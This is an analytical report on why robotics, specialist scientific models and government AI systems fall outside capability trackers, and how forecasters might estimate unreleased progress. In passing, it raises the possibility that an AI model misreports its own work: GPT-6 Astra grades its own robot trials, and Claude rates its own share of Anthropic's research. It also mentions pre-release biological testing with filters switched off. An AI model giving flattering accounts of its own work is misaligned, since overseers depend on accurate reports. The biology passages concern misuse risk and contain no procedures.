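Robotics has many tests but no long-running trend that a forecaster could extend. The survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) found 160 benchmarks for robots and related systems. Results depend so heavily on the setup that one language model has scored from 22% to 85% on the same simulated benchmark. The most striking published trend, a doubling every 54 days, covers only four months. Robot makers mostly publish videos and sales figures, and neither measures ability well.

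### Why outsiders rarely repeat a robot test

An outsider can check a language model's score with an account and the questions, but checking a robot's score requires the same arms, cameras and objects, laid out the same way. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by Grid Robotics, describes a simulation study that changed only details such as camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the most severe setting, the combined success rate of eight robot policies (software that turns camera images and instructions into movements) fell from 93% to 51%. *X2Real* (2026) adds that institutions also differ in their test sites and procedures, which makes real-robot results hard to reproduce.

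Trials on real robots are slow because somebody usually has to put the objects back after each attempt. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave each policy 180 such trials, ten for each of 18 tasks, compared with METR's roughly 1,000 runs per language model. The best policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 23 trials and the runner-up in 13, a difference that could just about be due to chance.

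Robots also break during testing. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) mentions a team that stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms after 33 trials because the model's unsafe commands had damaged the hardware.

All this makes a public leaderboard expensive to run. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on a roboticist's blog, itcanthink, describes a contest at Meta in which robots had to find and move household objects. About 60 teams submitted software for the simulated stage, but the organizers briefly tried only three entries on a real robot, a $25,000 model.

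Most people judge robots by their developers' videos, which are often short, edited and sped up. In September 2025, roboticist Benjie Holson posted 15 household challenges that he expected to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But *Where Autonomy Works*, a 2026 Epoch AI report by Rivière and Denain, put the company's average success rate on these tasks at around 52%. The company had also collected training data specifically for most of them, and it did not show that its robot could open any lock other than the ones in the videos.

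### Attempts at a common test

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for identical setups by comparing policies in pairs. An evaluator arranges any scene, picks any task and runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which. The conditions have to match only within that pair. Evaluators at seven institutions made 612 comparisons of seven policies, and the resulting ranking was more accurate than one from conventional testing at a single site.

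Like Arena's ratings for chatbots, RoboArena's ranking shows which policy is better but not how much more it can do. It has also had trouble with gaming. According to itcanthink, some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left assigned comparisons unfinished, and RoboArena now marks policies with few results.

RoboDojo reports success rates, so it could show a trend. In July 2026, the best of 30 policies succeeded in 8.8% of trials on its 42 simulated tasks, while human experts operating the simulated arms succeeded in 76%. On real robots, π0.5 succeeded in 12.8% of trials and human operators in 100%. The simulated and real rankings agree only partly. InternVLA-A1 ranked second among the ten policies tested on real robots, but eighth among the same ten in simulation.

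By September 10, the best trained policy, DM0.5, had reached 19.3% in simulation. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reported 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that nobody had fine-tuned for the tasks. GPT-5.5, released about four months before Astra, had scored 0.9%. A trend fitted to those two models' scores would double every four weeks, which shows how unreliable a trend based on two data points is.

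Later teams got much higher scores from Astra on the same benchmark. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists 46.9% with a library of mostly task-specific tools, and 85.0% with general tools and about a page of guidance per task. Some teams also allowed far more steps. One system scored 47.1% but would have scored 1.0% under RoboDojo's own step limit.

Many simulations also pause while the model computes. One team estimated that RoboDojo's tasks allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion, while the team's model spent an average of 55 minutes computing. On difficult routes in RT-Safe, a test of movement through simulated cities, eight models finished safely 19.8% of the time when the simulation paused for them to compute and 0.7% when it didn't.

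Leet and colleagues, most of whom work at the evaluation group Robocurve, avoided this by using real robot arms. They tested nine language models on six RoboDojo tasks, with 120 trials for each model and setting and at most 40 actions per trial. Models got partial credit, such as 25% for putting the first of three objects in a safe. The best score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 60 days.

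That interval accounts for chance variation in the trials but not for the choice of tasks, and the trend line uses only the few models that set records. The top score is already 48.4%, so it can double only once more. GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials from video, including its own. The improvement is probably real, because the weaker models closed their grippers on nothing far more often, but the doubling time could easily be different on other tasks.

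The Robot Intelligence Index, which combined 22 benchmarks by early November, is the closest equivalent in robotics to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Of the 23 models that rank in the top three on at least one benchmark, 13 are in the bottom half on another, so a model's overall rank depends heavily on which benchmarks the index includes.

METR compared time horizons across domains in July 2025. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, horizons for using graphical computer programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. Tesla's driver-assistance software, also included in the comparison, was improving more slowly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

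| Test | What it uses | Latest result | Evidence for a trend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Real arms, paired comparisons | A ranking | None in absolute ability | Atreya and colleagues |
| RoboDojo, simulated | 42 tasks | Trained policies: 19.3% in September, up from 8.8% in July | Two dates | *An Unexpected Robot Policy* |
| RoboDojo, real | 18 tasks, three types of robot | 12.8% in July | One date | Chen and colleagues |
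| RoboLab-120 | 120 simulated tasks | GPT-6 Astra 74.8%, best trained policy 51.0% | One comparison | *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* |
| Robocurve's test | Real arms, six tasks | 48.4% | Doubling every 54 days, from the record-setters among nine models | Leet and colleagues |

Extending time horizons to robots would be difficult even with better data. Fithian suggests that the time a task takes a person may not be the best measure of its difficulty in robotics. A person can cap a pen in a couple of seconds, but in Robocurve's tests even strong models sometimes squeezed the cap so that it shot out of reach.

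### What robot developers disclose

Physical Intelligence is among the more open American developers. It has reported success rates of 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans, and outside researchers can train and test its π0.5 model themselves. Figure has published an hour of uncut video of its humanoid sorting packages, about four times slower than a worker and with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Google DeepMind has shown its robots plugging in cables and lacing shoes. But neither Figure nor Google DeepMind has a model among the 30 in RoboDojo's July ranking, so outsiders cannot use it to compare their models with π0.5.

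The largest Chinese humanoid makers disclose more about their business. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) says AgiBot had revenue of almost 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026 and had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September. Unitree reported revenue of 1.8 billion yuan for the first nine months. Neither company's figures include a success rate. Other Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and Galaxea, have models in RoboDojo's rankings, so Chinese developers are not especially secretive about their robot software.

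Unitree's robots are also hard to rate because other organizations write software for them, and a new program can quickly change what the same robot can do. The Chinese company MindOn programmed a Unitree humanoid to water plants, which it did with some spillage. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes language models controlling a Unitree robot dog.

Robot developers are more likely than language-model developers to invent their own tasks and decide what counts as success. Both choose which results to publish, but language-model developers usually report scores on tests that their rivals also use, and outsiders can pay to use most of the models and check those scores. As a result, outsiders now have better evidence on how well GPT-6 Astra controls a robot arm than on how well Figure's software controls its robot.

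### Shipments, prices and hours of work

Sources disagree on how many robots have shipped, which makes shipments less useful as a substitute measure of progress. The counts below, all for the first half of 2026, come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) and 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

| Who counted | Which humanoids | Number | Source |
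|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 | ChinaTechNews |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | Over 22,000 | ChinaTechNews |
| IDC | Worldwide | Nearly 25,000 | Gasgoo |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese vendors | Over 30,000 | ChinaTechNews |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | Shipped by China | Over 40,000 | 廖 |

The two highest figures cover only China but exceed every estimate for the whole world. Estimates of China's share also differ. IDC puts it at 77.9%, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts it above 97%. Both could be right if IDC counts robots shipped to China and TechNode counts robots made by Chinese companies.

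IDC's count rose 432% in a year and Counterpoint's nearly 300%, so shipments doubled roughly every five or six months. Each rate comes from just two half-years, and neither measures ability. A humanoid that performs tea ceremonies at a theme park, as one of AgiBot's does, counts as much as one on an assembly line. AgiBot shipped the most humanoids in the world, but its GO-1 model came 21st of 30 in RoboDojo's simulation, with a success rate of 0.5%. (GO-1 dates from 2025, and AgiBot may have better software now.)

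Prices are no better as a measure of ability. Rivière and Denain list a Unitree humanoid at $13,500 and Figure's at $130,000, but a robot's price can fall because its motors get cheaper, without the robot becoming more capable. Prices are more useful for estimating how many customers will buy a robot once it works.

Factory and warehouse deployments are stronger evidence, since a customer has decided that the robot is worth paying for. Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows varied items at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems are over 99% reliable. But Amazon can design the warehouse around the robot, so its performance there says little about how well it would work in a home. Most of Amazon's more than one million robots have limited autonomy, so counting them would be misleading.

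Hours of unaided operation come closest to measuring ability, provided the developer also reports the task, the success rate and every human intervention. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours without help, and it folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success. The robot took about 1.7 minutes per napkin, at roughly 60% of human speed, so each task would take a person about a minute, and the run does not show a 24-hour time horizon.

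The long run was possible partly because a badly folded napkin doesn't spoil the next one. If a job had 850 steps that all had to go right, a robot with the same 99.4% success rate would finish it only about 0.6% of the time (0.994^850). Furniture assembly is closer to that kind of job, although a robot that could notice and fix its mistakes would do better.

### Forecasting physical work

Astra's first RoboDojo result suggests that robots will not simply follow the software trend, even though a general language model has now beaten every trained policy on the benchmark. On tasks with open-ended instructions, Astra succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for DM0.5. On precision tasks, it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 17% for DM0.5. Better language models clearly help robots understand what to do, but much physical work also needs accurate movement, which seems to improve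 separately.

Speed and cost matter too. In Robocurve's tests, Astra's fastest setting completed 54 subtasks an hour at $4.51 each, or about $245 an hour for the model alone. The cheapest model cost about $5.50 an hour but completed only 14 subtasks in that time. Since a subtask can be as small as putting one object in a safe, neither would replace a warehouse worker. Speed and cost are both improving quickly, so these figures may soon be out of date.

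A forecast of AI's economic effects therefore needs a separate estimate for robots. Suppose that 40% of the labor in an industry is physical and AI takes over the rest at no cost. Even if all the workers moved to the physical jobs, output could rise at most 2.5-fold (1 ÷ 0.4) until robots could do some of those jobs. A forecaster who applied a software doubling time to the whole industry would miss that limit. Once robots are capable enough, companies still have to build them, whereas they can copy a new language model as fast as they can find computers to run it.

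A list of real jobs is probably the best starting point for such an estimate. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 11 industrial and household tasks and found only one, warehouse picking, in full commercial use. Three more worked well in laboratories, and the other seven were further off. Repeating the exercise every few months would produce a trend useful to economists, but so far there is only one set of grades, and it predates GPT-6 Astra.

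## Which scientific and government systems fall outside general-purpose trackers?

General-purpose trackers cover specialized scientific models poorly and government systems hardly at all. Epoch AI has listed 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, and general benchmarks could not score most of them. The US government's list of its own AI uses has 3,611 entries for 2025 but leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Neither gap is likely to change forecasts of general ability much, but forecasts of a particular ability, such as designing proteins or breaking into computers, could be badly wrong because that ability may depend on tools and data that general tests leave out.

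### Why scientific models don't fit the usual charts

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The ESM models learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and the Arc Institute's Evo models do the same with DNA. None of these systems can attempt a coding or mathematics problem, so the ECI, which can compare models only through tests they have in common, can't compare them with general-purpose models.

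Each field has its own measures instead, and there is no sensible way to rank a good weather forecast against a good protein structure. A protein language model such as ESM-2 estimates how likely each amino acid is at each position, and a mutation to a very unlikely one will often damage the protein. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, notes that these estimates correlate with laboratory measurements of mutations' effects, although the models were not trained on those measurements. Researchers judge weather models by comparing forecasts with the weather that followed, and materials models partly by whether the crystals they propose are stable.

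Model databases have more flexible inclusion criteria than capability indices. Epoch AI accepted Google DeepMind's GraphCast as state of the art because it did well against other weather models on a weather database, even though that database wasn't a standalone benchmark. A scientific model can therefore be labeled "notable" without appearing in any capability index.

Training compute can be compared across all these models, but it is a misleading measure of their ability. In Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the known figures run from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest biology runs are about a hundred times smaller than frontier ones. Epoch thinks the availability and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and then a marked slowdown.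 AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2 all came out after 2021, when anyone judging ability by compute would have thought the field was stalling.

More compute still helps. While building a protein model called GPT-4b micro, OpenAI found that larger models trained on more data improved predictably on protein benchmarks. But in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI warns that such computer-only tests are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. Laboratory results are better evidence but are slower and more expensive to get.

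AlphaEvolve, an algorithm-discovery system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, doesn't fit a compute chart because it had no large training run of its own. The chart can show only the training runs of the Gemini models it uses. Those models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969. Like the proofs by unreleased general models, this result is the best of many attempts.

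Specialized training can make a model look worse on a general tracker. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connected a language model to a component that outputs protein structures. After the protein training, the model's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. An index built from such questions would record that decline but not the model's new scientific ability.

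### An inventory of biology models

Epoch's biology inventory is the largest attempt to fill this gap. Epoch's staff collected roughly 34,000 candidate papers, then used language models to pick out those that described a relevant AI model and another language model to extract the details. They manually reviewed the 72 models they considered notable. A biology model can count as notable if its paper has at least 100 citations, compared with 5,000 in Epoch's main database, or if it meets another criterion, such as publication in Nature or Science.

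Protein engineering and small-molecule design account for nearly half of the models. About a fifth (253) are adaptations of earlier models, including 58 built on ESM-2, so counting models overstates the number of independent advances. Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards against misuse; the share is 95% among frontier language models and 1.4% among the rest.

Universities built most of the models in the inventory, but this may partly reflect who publishes. Epoch AI says it has little insight into models that drug and biotechnology companies develop for themselves. For example, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, could keep successors to AlphaFold internal. Epoch also excluded about 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually.

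The inventory can't show how fast biological AI is improving because it records a model's size, data and openness but not its performance. According to the forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, basic measurements of what these models can do are still missing.

Some trackers leave information out deliberately. Epoch removed the details of safeguards from the public version of its inventory and gives them only to people with a legitimate interest. According to the *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools doesn't name the tools it assessed. Withholding the names makes sense for an index of dangerous tools, but it prevents outsiders from checking the ratings or following one tool over time.

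### General models that design proteins

General-purpose models can now do some of the work of specialized ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, reports laboratory evidence that the models' designs bound to five targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen spot on a larger one, and that 35 of the 322 tested in the laboratory showed signs of binding. In the first campaign, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but a specialized model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates.

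Anthropic had published a similar experiment in August. Vonk (2026) writes in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* that Claude chose which existing specialist models to install and run, and that two outside companies made and tested the proteins.

| | OpenAI's experiment | Anthropic's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-6.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview |
| What the general model did | Proposed protein shapes | Chose and ran specialist design tools |
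| Designs that bound | 35 of 322 (10.9%) | 354 of 1,320 (26.8%) |
| Targets with at least one binder | 5 of 5 | 14 of 15 |

Claude's higher success rate doesn't show that it designs proteins better, because the two companies used different targets, and targets vary a lot in difficulty. OpenAI got 18 binders for one target, IL-17A, and only one for another, TrkA. If it tested about the same number of designs for each, its success rate ranged from under 2% to about 28%.

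Filtering can change the rate just as much. Suppose only 1% of a model's raw designs would bind. A filter that keeps 90% of those and 8% of the others would raise the rate among the designs that reach the laboratory to about 10%:

0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.08 × 99) ≈ 10%

A single percentage therefore describes the whole system on a particular set of targets. For it to be useful in a trend, a tracker would also have to record:

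- the version of the general model and of every specialist tool
- which of them did each step
- how many designs the system made, how many the laboratory tested, and what counted as binding
- the targets
- how much human guidance and computing the system received

Epoch's biology inventory already has a field that links an agent to the models it uses, which covers part of the first item. To find out how much GPT-6.2 itself contributed, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on the same targets with a specialist model proposing the shapes.

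On other tasks, general models range from much worse than specialist systems to apparently better. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 at predicting protein structures from sequence alone, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. But on PoseBusters, a test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialist system DiffDock-L scored 50%. DiffDock-L is a weak baseline, since Google DeepMind reported about 76% for AlphaFold 3 in 2024. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may have memorized some of the public structures in these tests.

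Some models are hard to classify as either general or specialized. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* describes a model that OpenAI tuned for scientific work and that beat GPT-5.4 in all five scientific categories OpenAI tested. If a tracker counts GPT-Rosalind as a general model, some of the apparent progress in biology will come from tuning, but leaving it out would miss a real improvement in what scientists can use.

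### What this does to scientific forecasts

Adding every specialist model to a general capability index would barely change its trend, because these models can't do most of what the index measures. But leaving them out distorts trends for particular abilities. A chart of protein structure prediction that included only general models would still show them failing in November 2026, six years after AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins.

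The trend in biological danger probably needs correcting most. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, runs a dashboard covering general models from nine companies, with an index that uses the ECI's method. This is much better than inferring biological ability from general scores, but an attacker could combine a general model with specialist tools, so a test without those tools can give too low a score.

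Trackers can also misjudge how fast a danger is growing. A specialist tool poses a limited danger when only a few hundred experts can operate it, but the danger grows when a general agent learns to run it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents can already choose and operate several such tools. The number of people able to use these tools could then rise suddenly, even if neither the tools nor the model's knowledge of biology has improved much.

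Agents may also make it less important whether a particular tool is public. OpenAI switched off its biological filters for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did very well at reproducing published biological AI tools. An agent that can rebuild a tool from its paper doesn't need the original, but it would have more trouble rebuilding a drug company's unpublished model, especially one that depends on private data.

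### Three kinds of government system

Public trackers reveal different amounts about government AI, depending on who built it and whether anyone adapted it.

| System | Example | What a public tracker can show |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model supplied to an agency | Claude at the Pentagon | The model's ability, but not its use |
| Commercial model adapted for classified work | Anthropic's Claude Gov | The ability of the public version |
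| System built by or for a state | A Chinese military language model | Usually nothing |

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Pentagon used Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, to help capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. No one could tell from Claude's public benchmark scores what it did in the operation or how much it helped.

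Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for US national security agencies in June 2025. It said the models refused less often when handling classified material and better understood intelligence documents. Refusing less often doesn't necessarily mean a model is more capable, as the filters on Claude Fable 5 showed.

Governments also build their own systems. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from the newsletter China: Technosphere, describes a language model launched in 2023 for planning and intelligence analysis. Its training data reportedly included intercepted signals and reports from human sources. The US Department of Energy is developing models for science, energy and security under a program called the Genesis Mission.

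### What official inventories leave out

The United States publishes an unusually detailed list of its government's AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to list uses that are in development, in pilot testing, in operation or recently retired. It exempts the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system. It also exempts research unless the work is meant to produce a tool for the agency, already influences decisions about individuals, or has approval to move into operations.

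The research exemption could leave out some of the most interesting models. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* refers readers to other pages for information about the department's scientific foundation models.

Agencies can also withhold entries from their public inventories where the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency. The Justice Department listed 315 entries but said its inventory was incomplete because it had withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

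Even a complete entry reveals little about what a system can do. Agencies list the system's purpose, its stage of development and any vendor's name, but the form has no field for the model's version or test scores. For high-impact uses in full operation, agencies must say whether they tested the system before deployment, but the form doesn't require the results. OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including writing code with AI, so an agency that hands most of its programming to AI agents might have just one line about it in its inventory.

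The inventory is better for tracking adoption, although its growth rate depends on which 2024 total is used. Government Executive (2026) reports that the 3,611 uses in 2025 were 105% more than the 1,757 in 2024. FedScoop puts the increase at nearly 70% because it uses 2,133, which it says was the final 2024 total. The number of agencies also rose from 41 to 56, so some of the growth may come from wider reporting. About 9% of the 2025 entries are uses that agencies had already retired.

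Britain has a similar system, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which also allows exemptions for national security.

### What Chinese procurement records show

China publishes no comparable list of military uses, so researchers study what its armed forces try to buy. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted systems to support commanders' decisions, detect American ships and submarines, recover deleted data, and make and spot deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

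Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, and the collection contains nothing classified. They didn't count requests by military task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The collection is therefore good evidence of what the PLA wants but can't show which abilities are growing fastest.

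Later records show the PLA adopting commercial language models. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek models and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents and analyze flight paths, and another for a cybersecurity training system capable of "intelligent attack". The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some powerful institutions in the PLA support using DeepSeek while others remain skeptical.

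### How much ability could states be hiding?

One view is that states depend on commercial models and so have little hidden basic capability. McFaul and Bresnick say that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories build China's most capable models. Their examples fit this view. In one, from May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to do research with DeepSeek and Qwen models much smaller than DeepSeek's best. The laboratory was clearly not planning to build a frontier model, because 16 H100s at 40% utilization perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year and would need over 2,000 years to match Epoch's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 3.

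But procurement records make this view look better supported than it is. The PLA published these requests partly to attract companies it hadn't worked with before, so they ask for things commercial companies can supply. A secret program would look for suppliers in other ways. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that state-owned companies still lead in AI-related defense contracts. Chip counts can't rule out a secret program either, because Epoch's estimate of the chips smuggled into China spans a range of more than a million chips.

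The opposing view is that secret data, tools and uses give states abilities that no public test shows, even without a better basic model. Suppose a public model can break into 10% of a set of computers, and an intelligence agency gives it knowledge of secret software flaws that let it break into 30% of the rest, for a total of 37%. If the next public model manages 20% alone, the agency's version reaches 44%. A public test would show the success rate doubling from 10% to 20%, while the agency's rate rose by only about a fifth, from 37% to 44%.

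I find the first view more convincing for general ability, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and scarce engineers, and a state can get most of the benefit by adapting a model that a company has already paid to develop. The second view is stronger for particular uses. Intelligence agencies undoubtedly have data and hacking tools that the public doesn't, though it's much less certain how much AI adds to those tools. The Chinese military model from 2023 shows that a state has tried training on secret data, but one newsletter's account isn't enough to establish that the data made the model much better.

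Government secrecy probably adds little to the error that company release delays already cause in forecasts of general AI ability. An American agency with early access to an unreleased model might be a few months ahead of the public, while a PLA unit that adapts an open-weight model starts with the same model anyone else can download. Forecasts of hacking, surveillance or autonomous weapons could be much less accurate, and outsiders lack the scores to estimate by how much. Procurement requests can give a date by which a military already wanted such a system, but those dates are getting harder to check because the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online.

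## How can a forecaster estimate what the trackers leave out?

Forecasters can estimate a rough range for hidden progress by combining several kinds of indirect evidence, although none measures it well. The correction is often modest for questions about public models. In the example below, it lowers the estimated chance that a public model reaches a certain score by mid-2027 from 80% to 67%.

### Compute accounting

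If outsiders know what a company spent on research computing and can estimate what its released models cost to train, the difference is the most it could have spent on models it didn't release. Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, which implies $2 billion of research spending in 2024 and $5 billion in total.

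The final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between roughly April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million, or 10% of its spending on research compute. Most of that went to GPT-4.5. For that model, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. The accounting assumption matters less, since spreading OpenAI's research costs over three years instead of two would lower the released share only to about 8%.

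MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) could only estimate that model's cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls from 22.6% to about 12%.

The other 90% also pays for small experiments, synthetic data and tests of ideas, much of which goes into the next public model, so it shouldn't all be counted as hidden models. Epoch also matches spending to models released about a quarter later. If a company held back a finished model for six months, its cost could count as unreleased work even though the model was only late.

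The estimate is also getting old. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but the breakdown still covers only 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI has a reported training figure of $4.1 billion, but nobody can do the subtraction with much confidence without compute figures for the Claude models. Compute accounting is good evidence that a company had the resources to build better unreleased models, but it can't show that those models exist.

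The rental price of chips is a cruder signal of the same kind. Todd noted that it had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026. Such a rise could come from companies finding more valuable internal uses for chips, but it could just as easily come from customers buying more coding help from public models.

### Companies' figures about their own work

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, a figure that LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) used in its headline. Anthropic also reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) made the understandable but large mistake of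 treating this as 45 times the productivity.

By a rough calculation, 45 times as much code speeds up research by much less than a factor of 45. Suppose coding and everything else a researcher does matter equally, so that useful output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Then 45 times the code makes a researcher about 6.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and on Cotra's simple assumptions a 6.7-fold gain in labor makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. If three quarters of the new code is padding or work nobody would have bothered to do by hand, overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast.

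Those results are close to METR's estimate of a doubling, but the agreement is weak evidence because a different guess at any step would change them. The code figures alone can't show the pace of progress. The Decoder had earlier reported Anthropic's figure for the second quarter of 2026, an eightfold increase in code per engineer. Even allowing for slightly different baselines, code per engineer rose about fivefold in a quarter, and no measure of Anthropic's models sped up nearly that much.

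The share of code is even less useful as a trend. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported the same "over 90%" in January, for the software behind new versions of Claude. In August, Anthropic said only that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The definitions may differ, and a share this close to 100% has little room to rise, however much the models improve. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

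In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No category reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

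This is closer to what forecasters want, because it covers more than code. But the share of categories above a threshold can jump even when the underlying degree of automation rises smoothly. If the categories' degrees of automation follow a bell curve, going from 1% to 26% above the threshold takes a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. A second shift of the same size would put about 85% above it, whereas another 26-fold increase would give an impossible 676%. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nears full automation by the end of that year. Those dates depend heavily on which curve is right and on whether Claude rates its own contribution fairly.

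Anthropic also has reasons to stress automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan. Penalties for misleading investors make fabricated figures unlikely, but they don't stop a company from choosing flattering measures. OpenAI's figures can be just as hard to use in a forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling every month. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but this growth mainly reflects spending and gives very little indication of how good the next model will be.

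### Staff statements, leaks and anonymous entries

A lab's staff can compare an unreleased model with the public one, so their descriptions of it deserve some weight. OpenAI officials called GPT-6 Astra significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and they were right that it was stronger. Epoch AI later gave Astra an ECI of 166 and Sol 162, a lead equal to about three months of progress. But Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167, and a reader could not have inferred that from the officials' description.

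Forecasts by staff, however, can be too optimistic. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of production code within six months. Tech Newsday reported Anthropic's claim to have reached that level ten months later, but the claim covered only one company's code. Early reports can also look less impressive once checked, as happened when Anthropic followed up reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own.

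Leaked documents can be more specific. The draft announcement of Mythos Preview that Fortune found turned out to be genuine, and it gave outsiders 12 days' notice of a model that Anthropic's staff had already been using for 30 days. People remember accurate leaks, but few keep a record of the false ones, which a forecaster also needs to judge how far to trust the next leak.

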